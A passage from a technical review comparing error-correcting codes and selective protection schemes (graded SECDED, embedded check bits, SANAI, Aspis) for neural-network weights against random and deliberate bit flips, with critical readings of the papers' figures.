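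For safety-critical uses, the team proposes adding a check bit and using only odd patterns. By the paper's counts, however, the BF16 codeword doesn't need another check bit. Its 96 guarded bits already fit into the 120 odd patterns, so ordinary SECDED could protect them in the same space and still detect every double error among them. The even patterns may make the circuit smaller, since some involve only two checks, but the data fits without them.

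### What the design saves

The codec (encoder and decoder) takes 27.8% less area than one for uniform SECDED. The design also splits the memory in two, keeping the more important bits and all the check bits at 1.8 volts and running the low-order part at 1.2 volts. Mubarik and colleagues estimate that this reduces the energy of a BF16 read by about 17%, not counting the energy used to convert between the two voltages. The split adds about 4% to the area of the memory block.

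The net energy saving is much less clear. The paper reports that the voltage converters use 16 femtojoules per read, or 2.1% of the block's read energy, so a read must take about 760 femtojoules. It puts the net BF16 saving at 6.3 femtojoules, less than 1% of that. It is hard to see how both this figure and the 17% can describe the same read.

In absolute terms, splitting a 64 KB memory block adds about 1,200 square micrometres on a 7 nm manufacturing process. The smaller codec saves only about 50 square micrometres, using the paper's conversion from the older process on which the team designed it. The split therefore makes the chip larger overall, and the case for it depends on the energy saving.

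The design saves little memory capacity. A codeword takes 136 bits regardless of how many low-order bits are left unprotected, while uniform SECDED over the same 128 data bits would take 137. The common arrangement of 8 check bits per 64 data bits would take 144, but 7 of the 8 bits saved relative to it come from using a longer codeword. The "ECC savings" of 37.5 to 62.5% in the paper's summary are the shares of bits left unprotected, not memory freed.

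The team's reliability estimates are for 8 MB of on-chip SRAM, with 1,000 random flips per megabit in every billion hours.

| Protection | Failures per billion hours (FIT) | Average time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64,000 | 1.8 years |
| Uniform SECDED | about 0.004 | 28.5 million years |
| SECDED on all but two low bits of each BF16 number | about 0.006 | 19.0 million years |
| AMD's three levels | about 0.005 | 22.8 million years |
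| AMD's three levels, with low-order bits at reduced voltage | about 127 | about 900 years |

These figures don't count flips in unguarded bits as failures. With five of every 16 data bits unguarded, as in the circuit the team designed, about 20,000 such flips would occur per billion hours. Leaving them out is reasonable only if they are harmless, as the stress test indicated.

The last row is also the only one that saves energy, because the saving depends on the reduced voltage. An average of 900 years between failures on each device means about 1,100 failures a year across a million devices running constantly. The team expects these failures to be wrong corrections in upper fraction bits, most of them harmless. A smaller voltage reduction would make failures rarer but save less energy.

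### The weights keep full protection

AMD's design relaxes protection only for values the chip computes during inference. Weights and inputs keep full ECC. The chip soon replaces a computed value but keeps reusing a damaged weight. Mubarik and colleagues report that sign-bit errors in Llama-3 8B's BF16 weights raised its perplexity to about 130,000. (The paper doesn't make clear whether this took one flip or a flip in every weight.) They believe the low fraction bits of weights are also expendable, but leave a graded code for weights to future work. The limits of 6, 4 and 15 bits therefore can't simply be applied to stored weights.

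The savings would differ too. A device constantly writes computed values, so protecting them requires both an encoder and a decoder. The maker can encode the weights before shipping, so protecting those requires only a decoder and check bits on the device.

*UniCASE* (Hassan and Rehman, 2026) uses a graded code for weights. It shortens each floating-point weight to 11 bits and puts 5 check bits in the same 16-bit word. Hassan and Rehman flipped bits at each position to see which ones mattered. The code gives the strongest protection to the check bits and to the four most important data bits, where errors reduce accuracy by up to 80%. The decoder can repair a single flip or two or three adjacent flips among these bits. It can repair only single flips in the next four bits and none in the lowest three.

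Giving all 16 bits the strongest protection would take 46 patterns, but 5 check bits provide only 32. The graded code needs up to 30% less encoding and decoding logic than a conventional code of this kind. In tests without faults, shortening the weights reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in three image classifiers, including MobileNetV2. Those tests used small image collections. The fault tests used random bit flips, so they do not show how the code would perform against an attacker.

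Grouping bits from the same position into their own codewords reduces storage further, because the unprotected positions then need no check bits. Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025) propose this for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM beside large AI processors, in *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*. They tested three language models on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, while flipping one in 1,000 bits in one part of the BF16 numbers at a time. In the worst case, errors in the exponent cut the score to 38.1% of its normal level, errors in the sign to 84.2%, and errors in the fraction to 94.0%.

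They conclude that the exponent always needs protection and that the sign and fraction can have less or none. With 64-byte codewords, protecting only the exponent left 93.5% of memory bandwidth for useful data at that error rate, compared with 80.9% for protecting everything. But the paper's headline figure of at least 94% of normal MMLU accuracy matches the test in which only the fraction had errors. To maintain that accuracy, a designer would have to protect the sign bits as well, which is advisable anyway because an attacker could choose which signs to flip.

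*Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, makes the number of protected bit planes adjustable. Its full controller uses 17.5 watts, far too much for a small device, so an edge chip could use the same layout but would need a lower-power circuit.

### Few spare bits in INT8

INT8 weights have less room for unguarded bits than wide floating-point numbers do. Mubarik and colleagues say that 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats have too few fraction bits for their method to save anything. A similar argument applies to integers. Flipping the third-lowest bit of every INT8 weight changes each weight by four steps, which is the largest rounding error that 5-bit storage would cause. A device can therefore leave unguarded roughly as many low-order bits as the model's maker could have dropped from the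 format. If the maker has already chosen the smallest format that works, few bits can be left unguarded.

*LEAN* (2026) describes the extreme case. At about three bits per weight, a sign flip in almost any weight changes it by its full magnitude, so the code has to cover the whole model.

Random errors that affect only a few INT8 weights are easier to protect against. By place value, protecting the sign bit alone covers about half of the possible change to a weight, and protecting the top two bits covers 75%. But ordinary SECDED works poorly against bursts because it can't correct two flips in one codeword. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated particle strikes on the INT8 weights and biases of networks that predict numerical values. About a third of the strikes flipped two or more adjacent bits. SECDED let the device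 wait a median of 1.62 times as long between memory repairs if the designer accepted 5% more prediction error, but only 1.07 times as long at 50% more.

In a floating-point weight, the top exponent bit is the obvious one to protect first, because errors there dominate the damage in a way that errors in any single bit of an 8-bit integer do not. In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) assumed that some other method protected this bit in every weight. With the weights scaled to use the available range, the accuracy of ResNet-50 in FP16 then fell from 76.2% to 59.9% when one in 1,000 of the other bits was wrong. They tested an 8-bit fixed-point version at only one error in 10,000 bits because 8-bit models failed more often at the higher rate.

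Leaving some bits of each INT8 weight unprotected also saves little storage if the codeword covers only a few weights. The table shows how many check bits SECDED needs for 16 weights, or 128 bits of data.

| Guarded bits of each weight | Guarded bits in total | Check bits | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign only | 16 | 6 | 4.7% |
| Top two | 32 | 7 | 5.5% |
| Top four | 64 | 8 | 6.3% |
| All eight | 128 | 9 | 7.0% |

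Protecting one-eighth of the bits still takes two-thirds as many check bits as protecting all of them. To save more, the designer has to put high-order bits from more weights into each codeword. With 64 sign bits per codeword, SECDED adds only 1.6% to the weight memory.

*LEAN* goes much further with a BCH code, which can correct many flips in one codeword. Each codeword covers 1,023 sign bits from scattered addresses and can correct 19 flips, using 0.19 check bits per weight. In an INT8 model, that would add about 2.4% to storage, far less than the usual 12.5%. An attacker would need 20 flips in the same codeword to get past the correction, but a device may have to read more than a thousand weights to use one. The effectiveness of this kind of protection also varies between models. With a stronger code and some extra protected weights, 500 flips left VGG-16's accuracy unchanged but lowered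 ResNet-18's by 14 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 13.

The 32-bit values in an INT8 model suit a graded code better than the weights do. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports single-flip tests on an embedded network that labels every pixel of an image. Flips in the 8-bit weights had little effect except in the first layer. In the 32-bit biases, flips in bits 17 to 30 did serious harm, while those below bit 9 did none. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports a similar contrast in ResNet-18, where a random flip in a high-precision value typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points and one in a quantised weight caused no loss. The low-order bits of these high-precision values could go unprotected, but the values take up so little of the model that this would save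 almost nothing.

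## Hiding check bits inside the weights

Most of the codes described so far store their check bits in extra memory. An *embedded* code, such as UniCASE, stores them inside the weights, in bits the model doesn't need, so the model stays the same size. This helps when a microcontroller's flash is already full. However, the weights lose some precision, and the check bits can flip just like the data around them.

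### One spare bit in every small weight

Many INT8 weights contain a bit that carries no information. In two's complement, the bit below the sign bit repeats the sign bit whenever the weight lies between −64 and 63. For example, +37 is 00100101 and −20 is 11101100. The two bits differ only outside that range, as in +70, which is 01000110. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) found that at most 0.22% of the weights in each of nine image classifiers had a magnitude of 64 or more.

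The method divides the weights into blocks of eight, or 64 bits. If the first seven weights in a block are small, each has a spare bit, and those seven bits can hold the check bits of a SECDED code for the other 57. When the device reads the block, it corrects any single flip and then restores each spare bit by copying the sign bit. This needs only some extra wiring around an ordinary SECDED decoder. But a maker can't rewire the decoder in an existing chip, so software would have to do the decoding there.

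Large weights can appear anywhere in a block, and a list of their positions would take up extra memory. The method therefore retrains the model, and after each training step, software clips the first seven weights in every block to the range −64 to 63 so that only the eighth can be large. SqueezeNet's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 11.5% after the first step, but about four passes through the training data restored it. VGG-16 took 20 passes. A maker who has a finished model but no training data can't use this method.

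The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three networks lost when one in 1,000 weight bits was wrong.

| Protection | Extra storage | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 21.9 | 73.0 | 64.8 |
| Parity on each weight, with faulty weights set to zero | 12.5% | 1.0 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| SECDED | 12.5% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| SECDED in the spare bits | 0% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

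The embedded code worked as well as ordinary SECDED, as it should, because both correct one flip in every 64 bits of weights.

### Other embedded codes

*Weight nulling* is an older and simpler method. *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors* (Qin, Sun and Vucinic, 2017) uses one bit of each 16-bit weight as a parity bit. If a weight fails its parity check, the device replaces it with a default value. Losing a few weights does little harm, but if 6% of bits are wrong at random, about 44% of weights fail the check and must be replaced.

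Fuengfusin and Tamukoh's *Value-aware parity* corrects two bit flips per codeword and needs no retraining. It uses 14 check bits for 50 data bits and stores each weight as one sign bit, two integer bits and five fraction bits. In weights smaller than 0.5, the check bits replace the two integer bits, which carry no information there. In larger weights, they replace the two lowest bits, which slightly reduces precision.

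Lee and Yang, in *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network*, report that networks kept full accuracy at error rates averaging 15.1 times those tolerated by Guan and colleagues' method and 122.5 times those tolerated by weight nulling. They describe the storage overhead as reduced, not zero. The decoder has to know which weights are large, and recording this would take some space.

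Two other methods are *opportunistic parity* (2021), which puts parity bits inside blocks of weights, and *E3-CODE* (2026), which applies the same embedded error-correcting code to every layer. Rahaman and colleagues compare these methods with their own design, SANAI. The table shows the share of original accuracy that each method preserved under bursts of errors, averaged over eight combinations of network and data set.

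| Method | 1.5% of bits wrong | 3% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight nulling | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Opportunistic parity | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Value-aware parity | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| E3-CODE | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| E3-CODE-H, a stronger version | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| SANAI | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

SANAI's lead over E3-CODE-H is small and comes mainly from compact networks. On ImageNet, at the highest error rate, E3-CODE-H kept 98.2% of ResNet-50's accuracy and SANAI kept 97.2%. The figures for the older methods come from the E3-CODE paper, which used different trained networks. The comparison may also favour SANAI because the older methods store check bits next to the data, where one burst of errors can hit both, while in SANAI's main tests its check bits are assumed to stay intact.

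### Is the space really free?

Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) object in *ESupNNet* that hidden check bits still add overhead on a constrained device, because the maker could have removed the spare bits and used less hardware. For example, each of Guan and colleagues' blocks contains 57 bits of weights and 7 check bits. Compared with a model packed into 57 bits per block, the overhead is 12.3%, about the same as for ordinary SECDED.

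Whether the objection matters depends on the hardware. Most edge software handles weights in whole bytes, so a seven-bit weight takes up eight bits anyway, and using the spare bit as a check bit requires no extra memory. But two four-bit weights fit in a byte. If the model works almost as well with four-bit weights, the maker could halve the memory they occupy and use a fraction of the savings for SECDED check bits.

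Stegano-ECC, a 2026 code, hides check bits in the less important bits of each weight. Cano-Páez and colleagues, who propose a rival method that leaves the weights unchanged, report that with one in 10,000 bits wrong, accuracy under Stegano-ECC fell by 15 percentage points on MobileNetV2 and 45 on ResNet-50. A hidden code that can correct only one flip per codeword may therefore fail at fairly low error rates.

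### How SANAI works

SANAI protects the most fragile layers and hides their check bits in the most robust ones. It ranks the layers by fault injection, flipping 2% of the bits in one layer at a time. It then selects layers, starting with the most fragile, until they contain a chosen share of the weights, usually between 10% and 40%. The remaining layers become *carriers* for the check bits. The method needs test images but no retraining, and sorting the layers is much faster than the optimisation that earlier embedded codes used.

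In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the layers that contain the most harmful 1% of weights make up 24.8% of the network. Protecting those layers kept accuracy at 95.0% when 6% of their bits were wrong.

The next step is to encode the top three or four bits of each protected weight with a BCH code. The strong version adds 88 check bits to 48 data bits (the top three bits of 16 weights or the top four bits of 12) and corrects up to 12 bit flips. A lighter version adds 32 check bits to 96 data bits and corrects four flips. The strong version needs 1.8 check bits per data bit, nearly as much storage as two extra copies of the data bits.

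The software then uses a secret key and a digital watermarking technique to hide the check bits in the carriers. In the simplest case, it combines each check bit with a pseudo-random bit generated from the key and writes the result into the lowest bit of a carrier weight. These stored bits look like noise to anyone without the key.

By default, SANAI hides five bits in each carrier weight it uses, leaving only three of the eight bits for the weight's own value. Hiding five bits can change a weight by as much as 16 low-order steps. Rahaman and colleagues state that a carrier weight moves by at most one such step, which can be true when it holds one hidden bit.

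They nonetheless report that hiding the bits does not reduce accuracy, but the evidence is not entirely clear. They give the same error-free accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 82.83%, in six configurations that hide different amounts of data, so the figure may have been measured before the bits were embedded. A designer should measure the accuracy loss on the finished file.

Finally, the key determines which weights share a codeword. Weights that are harmful to flip tend to be near one another, so if each codeword covered neighbouring weights, an attacker could overload one with a few flips in the same area. SANAI prevents this by shuffling the weights within each layer, so that neighbours go to unrelated codewords. Suppose a layer has 1,000 codewords that can each correct four flips. Without the shuffle, five well-placed flips overload a codeword. With it, an attacker who doesn't know the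 shuffle needs about 700 flips for an even chance of overloading any codeword. Rahaman and colleagues' rougher estimate is 400. A small layer gets less protection because the flips are spread over fewer codewords.

### Why the correctable share decides survival

A code that corrects more flips is not always better, because it may also have a longer codeword with more bits that can fail. If a codeword has n bits and each is wrong with probability p, it contains np errors on average. The decoder fails when the number of errors exceeds t, the most it can correct:

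P<sub>fail</sub> = Σ<sub>i=t+1…n</sub> C(n, i) p<sup>i</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−i</sup>

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. Failures are rare when p is well below t/n, the correctable share of the codeword, and become common as p approaches t/n. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 by protecting the top three bits in 23.4% of its weights. The last three columns show accuracy on ImageNet at different bit error rates.

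| Correctable flips, t | Codeword length, n | t/n | 6% BER | 10% BER | 12% BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 127 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 127 | 6.3% | 78.4% | 33.3% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 127 | 9.4% | 80.7% | 78.9% | 77.3% |
| 20 | 255 | 7.8% | 80.9% | 78.1% | 75.7% |

The code that corrects 20 flips did slightly worse at the two highest rates than the one that corrects 12, because its codeword is twice as long. (The lengths are those of the standard codes from which SANAI's are derived. The strong code's 48 data bits and 88 check bits add up to more than 127, so some of the 88 are probably padding.)

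The strong code still worked at a 12% BER, even though it can correct errors in only 9.4% of a codeword's bits, because the test left the check bits undamaged. Errors could occur only in the 48 data bits, and the code can correct 12 of those, or 25%. At a 12% BER, more than 12 of the 48 bits are wrong in only about 0.35% of codewords. If the check bits were also exposed to errors, a 127-bit codeword would contain 15 errors on average, and the decoder would fail about three-quarters of the time.

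### How much of a model can SANAI protect?

The check bits have to fit in the carriers, so protecting more layers increases the demand for space and reduces the supply. Let ρ be the share of weights protected and W the total number of weights. If the code adds p check bits for every k data bits (here p is a count, not an error probability), protecting K bits of each weight produces ρWKRp/k check bits, where R is the number of copies of each check bit. The carriers have room for (1 − ρ)WB/L bits, where B is the number of bits hidden in each group of L carrier weights. Setting the two equal gives the largest share that fits:

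ρ* = Bk / (Bk + LKRp)

With SANAI's usual settings (B = 5, k = 48, L = 1, R = 1 and p = 88), the limit is 240 / (240 + 264), or 48%, when protecting three bits of each weight, and 240 / (240 + 352), or 41%, when protecting four. It is much lower if the carriers have fewer spare bits.

| Bits hidden in each carrier weight | Limit with three bits protected | Limit with four bits protected |
|---|---|---|
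| 5 | 48% | 41% |
| 2 | 27% | 21% |
| 1 | 15% | 12% |

Rahaman and colleagues present 48% as the general limit, but most of their ImageNet tests protect four bits in about 40% of the weights, which leaves almost no spare room. Above the limit, the software stores the remaining check bits in the low-order bits of the protected layers, where the same errors can affect them.

This overflow may substantially reduce a model's accuracy. In a test with overflow and 6% of bits wrong, the MMLU score of the language model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. In a separate test with undamaged carriers, its perplexity did not change. A ResNet-18 run with 56.5% coverage also exposed some of the hidden bits to errors, and accuracy fell to 79.1%, compared with the 95.0% that the network kept with only 24.8% coverage.

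Models with four-bit weights (INT4) have too little room for the check bits. As precision falls, more layers become fragile, and the weights that carry the check bits have fewer bits to spare. Between INT8 and INT4, the check bits grow from about 13% to 70% of the model's bits, while the available space shrinks from about 62% to 18%. With six-bit weights, the method worked on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

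### Results with random errors

Most of the image classifiers stayed close to their original accuracy up to a 12% BER. The table gives a selection.

| Network and data set | Weights protected | No errors | 6% BER | 12% BER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 20.0% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 30.0% | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
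| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 40.9% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | 40% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 83.4% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 43.5% | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

(The ImageNet accuracies are unusually high. ResNet-18 starts at 76.1% here but at 69.8% in Guan and colleagues' tests, so the experimenters may have used an easier set of images.)

The quantisation method also matters. A ResNet-18 with scale factors learned during training fell to 27.4% accuracy at a 12% BER when 18.6% of its weights were protected. Doubling the share of protected weights raised accuracy to 85.8%.

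For the ordinary ResNet-18, protecting more layers brought little benefit. Raising coverage from 19.3% to 52.8% improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 percentage points at a 6% bit error rate and by 2 points at 12%, but required 2.7 times as many check bits. The gain would be even smaller at lower error rates.

The most important limitation is that errors in these tests occur only in the protected layers. If those layers hold 20% of the weights, a 12% BER means only 2.4% of the model's bits are wrong. Rahaman and colleagues argue that errors from low voltage and Rowhammer are often confined to one area of memory. But a device that lowers the voltage of its whole weight memory would have errors in the carriers too.

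The assumption also undermines the case for such an elaborate code. If part of the memory stays free of errors, the maker could store the fragile layers there, or the carriers could hold a plain copy of the protected bits. A plain copy would take one hidden bit per data bit instead of 1.8 and would correct every error in the protected bits.

One test did expose the carriers to the same error rate as the protected layers. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.9% at a 6% BER and 89.3% at 12%, compared with about 10% without protection at either rate. When the software stored the check bits in order instead of scattering them, accuracy at 12% was 78.8%. These results are more relevant to most devices, but they cover only one network. The result at 12% is surprising because the survival formula predicts that most codewords fail at that rate.

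### Results with chosen flips

Against deliberate attacks on ResNets, the shuffle mattered more than the strength of the code. In ResNet-18, 500 bit flips chosen by progressive bit search reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.1%. When the lighter code protected 10% of the weights but neighbouring weights shared codewords, the same flips put more than four errors in each of 22 codewords, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. With the same code and the shuffle, no codeword contained more than three errors, and accuracy returned to 94.9%.

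On ImageNet, the same protection worked only against smaller attacks.

| Chosen flips in ResNet-18, ImageNet | Accuracy without the shuffle | Accuracy with the shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 50 | 73.8% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| 150 | 11.9% | 70.6% |
| 250 | 0.0% | 50.6% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 1.5% |

With the shuffle, the code corrected every protected codeword, even after 500 flips. The damage came from flips in the unprotected 90% of the network. The result is still a large improvement on an unprotected ResNet-18, which 13 chosen flips can ruin. But the attacker had apparently selected the flips without accounting for the defence, and between 76% and 100% of them landed on protected weights. An attacker who avoided those weights could probably do the same damage with far fewer flips.

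Compact networks did worse, even with the strong code. After 500 bit flips, MobileNet-V2 reached 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 79% before the attack, and 35.0% on CIFAR-100. EfficientNet-B0 recovered to 60.9% on CIFAR-100 but stayed at 10.3% on CIFAR-10, about what guessing would achieve. In a separate test of these networks with the lighter code, the few codewords that still failed after shuffling were all in the final layer, where the attack had concentrated its flips.

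SANAI was more effective against attacks that try to make a network mistake one particular class for another. About 97% of the bit flips in these attacks hit the final layer, which SANAI protects. Across 132 pairs of ImageNet classes, SANAI reduced the attack's average success rate on ResNet-50 from about 98% to about 8%.

### Which layers to protect in a language model

SANAI ranks the layers of language models because testing each layer separately would take too long. A poor ranking can make the protection useless. Rahaman and colleagues flipped ten chosen sign bits in Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which reduced its MMLU score to 25.8%, about the level of guessing. Ranking layers by weight size selected 32 large layers but not the small attention layer that contained all ten flips, so the MMLU score stayed at 25.8%. Ranking them by each weight multiplied by its gradient selected 118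 smaller layers with about the same total number of weights. These included the attacked layer, so the MMLU score returned to its original 45.6%.

This is strong evidence against ranking weights by size, but it may overstate how well the gradient ranking would do against other attacks. The attack also used gradients and weight size to choose its flips, and the attack and the ranking both used the same kind of exam questions in their calculations.

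Coverage also mattered. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ten bit flips cut the MMLU score from 71.0% to 27.0%. Protecting 10% or 20% of the weights made no difference because those weights did not include the attacked layer. Protecting 30% covered that layer, and the score recovered completely.

Within a protected layer, SANAI can repair any number of sign flips if each codeword covers no more weights than the number of flips it can correct. The language-model version puts 12 weights in a codeword and corrects 12 flips. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.17 million sign flips did no lasting damage. This guarantee holds only if the check bits are intact. It does not extend to the version that protects three bits per weight, which puts 16 weights in a codeword.

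### An attacker who knows the code

To defeat the 12-flip code, an attacker must put at least 13 errors in one codeword, which means flipping two bits in at least one of its 12 weights. This was tested on Qwen2-0.5B, whose perplexity was 17.65 before the attack. Without protection, 26 chosen flips raised it to 11,935. The table shows the results with protection.

| Errors | Attacker knows the code, no shuffle | Shuffle, attacker lacks the key | Shuffle, attacker has the key |
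|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

Without the shuffle, the attacker needed roughly 600 errors to match the damage that 26 flips did to the unprotected model, about 23 times as many. With the shuffle and a secret key, none of the tested attacks had any effect. Rahaman and colleagues also say that the shuffle makes each error less damaging even when the attacker has the key. This was true at 650 errors but not at 1,300, where perplexity was more than three times as high as without the shuffle. In Llama-3.2-1B, an attacker with the key did more damage than an attacker did without the shuffle, at every error count used in both tests. The benefit therefore depends on keeping the key secret, which is difficult if the attacker controls the software that decodes the weights.

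The key gives little protection against copying, although Rahaman and colleagues describe copy protection as a possible use. A thief without the key can't repair memory errors, but doesn't need to if the copied weights are stored in reliable memory. With the wrong key and no memory errors, ResNet-18 still scored 94.9% on CIFAR-10.

### After a model update

Fine-tuning could destroy the hidden check bits by changing the weights that carry them. In tests on CIFAR-10, all the check bits in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 stayed the same through ten rounds of fine-tuning at moderate learning rates. At a much higher learning rate, at most 0.004% of them changed.

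Check bits can survive an update and still be out of date, because they were computed from the old protected weights. After fine-tuning at the highest rate, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 88.5%. The experimenters then added errors to 12% of the protected bits and repaired them with the old check bits, which apparently raised accuracy to 93.8%. Most likely, the decoder treated some of the new weights as errors and changed them back. A maker who wants to keep an update should recompute the check bits before releasing it.

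### A small checker that only raises an alarm

Decoding SANAI's strong code takes a lot of work for a small device. Each protected weight needs between 5.5 and 7.3 check bits, depending on whether the code covers three or four bits of the weight. At five check bits per carrier weight, software has to read more carrier weights than protected ones to repair a layer.

The researchers therefore designed a separate hardware checker that uses a simpler code. It takes weights in blocks of 16 and treats the top seven bits of each weight as data. The 14 check bits are in the lowest bits of 14 of those weights. As the weights travel from memory to the processor, the checker detects any one to four bit flips in a block. In a simulated 8 × 8 array of multipliers, the checker added 0.41% to the chip's area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, but no delay or memory. A conventional checker with separately stored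 check bits would add about 11% to the weight memory, or 1.22 MB for ResNet-18.

The deployed checker detects errors and raises a flag, but leaves the repair to software. For the checker to correct errors itself without slowing the processor, it would need a buffer as large as the whole weight file, 140 KB in the test network. When a block contained more errors than a correcting version could handle, that version silently changed correct bits in about 47% of such blocks. With the deployed checker, the processor keeps using the damaged weights until the software repairs them, so a device with real-time deadlines has to discard that result or wait.

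The checker suits rare bit flips, not the high error rates in SANAI's main results. About 72% of blocks contain at least one error at a 1% BER, and practically all do at 12%. At those rates, the flag would almost always be on, and software would have to decode the protected layers every time the device loaded them.

The secret in the checker is also fairly weak. It comes from a 20-bit shift register, which has only about a million possible starting values, and an observer can predict its output after seeing about 40 bits. Rahaman and colleagues suggest replacing the register with a small encryption circuit, which would take more chip area than the 0.41% they measured.

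## Copying, moving or checking the critical weights

Most of the codes described so far need a decoder, either a new circuit or software that takes up processor time. A device maker who buys a finished chip has simpler options: keeping spare copies of the critical weights, moving vulnerable data to safer memory, or checking the weights regularly and repairing any damage.

### Spare copies in software

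Aspis, a method by Schmedding and colleagues, uses software to make two extra copies of each of the weights with the highest Taylor scores when the model loads. Before each batch of images, it takes a majority vote among the three versions of each weight and corrects any that differs. The researchers tested it on FP32 networks, using a server with a large graphics card. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

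| Weights copied | Added run time | Added memory | Random faults that still caused misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 24 MB | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 257 MB | 1.2% |
| 100% | 4.0% | 2.5 GB | 0% |

Copying 1% of the weights stopped about 40% of the harmful faults, and copying 10% stopped no more. The score therefore seems to work very well for some critical weights and not at all for others, but this is based on only about 20 harmful faults. In Inception v3, copying 10% of the weights reduced the share of faults that were harmful only from 2.7% to 2.2%.

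In the paper's main result, two-bit faults in ResNet-50's 500 highest-scoring weights never caused misclassification when Aspis was used. But the software had copied all 500, so the test shows that majority voting works without showing that the list includes every weight that needs protection. The same limitation applies to the driving simulation, where copying 1% of the weights prevented every crash from faults in important weights.

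Aspis also needs a lot of memory relative to the size of the model. Guarding 1% of ResNet-50's convolution weights takes 24 MB, which the paper gives as 0.15% because the server was using about 16 GB. All the convolution weights together take up only 94 MB, so the overhead is a quarter of their size. Aspis keeps three lists of guarded weights, and PyTorch, the library it uses, stores four 8-byte coordinates with each 4-byte weight in a list. Each guarded weight therefore takes 108 bytes, 96 of which only record its position. Copying every weight without coordinates took 239 MB, less than Aspis used to guard 10%, but full copying ran far more slowly. An INT8 version with one 4-byte address and two 1-byte copies per guarded weight would need about 1.4 MB to guard 1%.

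Aspis's run-time overhead is low because the server processes images in batches of 512. A camera that processes one image at a time would have to run the check for every image or check less often. Aspis protects only convolution layers, which contain about 14% of VGG19's weights.

Schmedding and colleagues compared Aspis with Ranger, a method that needs no copies. Ranger limits each layer's outputs to the range seen in normal use, so a corrupted weight can't produce enormous values. It did almost as well as Aspis against random faults in ResNet-50, where 1.3% of faults still caused misclassification. But Ranger is unlikely to help an INT8 model, because the model's normal outputs already fill the whole integer range, as Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*.

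### Selective hardening on a microcontroller

Sharif and colleagues studied a different problem, bit flips in the processor's registers, which hold the numbers it is currently using. Their results are still useful here because they show the overhead of software protection on a simulated microcontroller-class processor.

Their software uses a checksum for fully connected layers, in which every input affects every output. Suppose the weights are (2, 3) for one output and (4, −1) for another, and the inputs are 5 and 2. The outputs are 16 and 18, which add up to 34. The maker can add the weights for each input in advance, giving (6, 2), and 6 × 5 + 2 × 2 is also 34. If a flip changes the 3 to 7, the outputs add up to 42 instead, and the mismatch reveals the error. A layer with m outputs and n inputs needs m × n multiplications, and the check adds only m + n.

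Each layer then adds biases, rescales the results to eight bits and clips them. The full version of the software does these steps twice and compares the results. The selective version omits checks that mainly catch single wrong values, because one wrong value rarely changes the network's final answer. The experimenters simulated 200,000 runs for each version of each network, with one register flip per run.

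| Network | Added run time, older methods | Added run time, full version | Added run time, selective version | Wrong answers, unprotected | Wrong answers, selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 45.1% | 23.5% | 11.3% | 6.2% | 0.0025% |
| Video | 48.9% | 24.6% | 12.6% | 2.4% | 0.0041% |
| Images (ResNet) | 17.1% | 14.4% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 0.0011% |

Selective hardening cut the added run time by at least half, with almost no increase in wrong answers. But the share of runs that corrupted the output probabilities without raising an alarm rose from below 0.2% to between 1.0% and 1.5%. This matters if the device acts on the network's confidence as well as the class it picks. The extra code and data increased memory use by less than 5%.

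These results don't apply directly to stored weights. The check for fully connected layers can catch a flipped weight because the maker computed the sums beforehand. The check for depth-wise convolutions, which are common in networks designed for phones, multiplies by the stored weights on both sides of the comparison. If a weight is already wrong in memory, both sides change by the same amount and the check passes.

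### Moving data to safer memory

The easiest way to move critical weights is to place them in an address range that the chip already protects with ECC. Some chips also have a small area of especially reliable memory. Zheng and colleagues designed their system, SAVE, for processors such as NVIDIA's Orin, and they treat about 5 to 6 MB of Orin's memory as free of bit flips.

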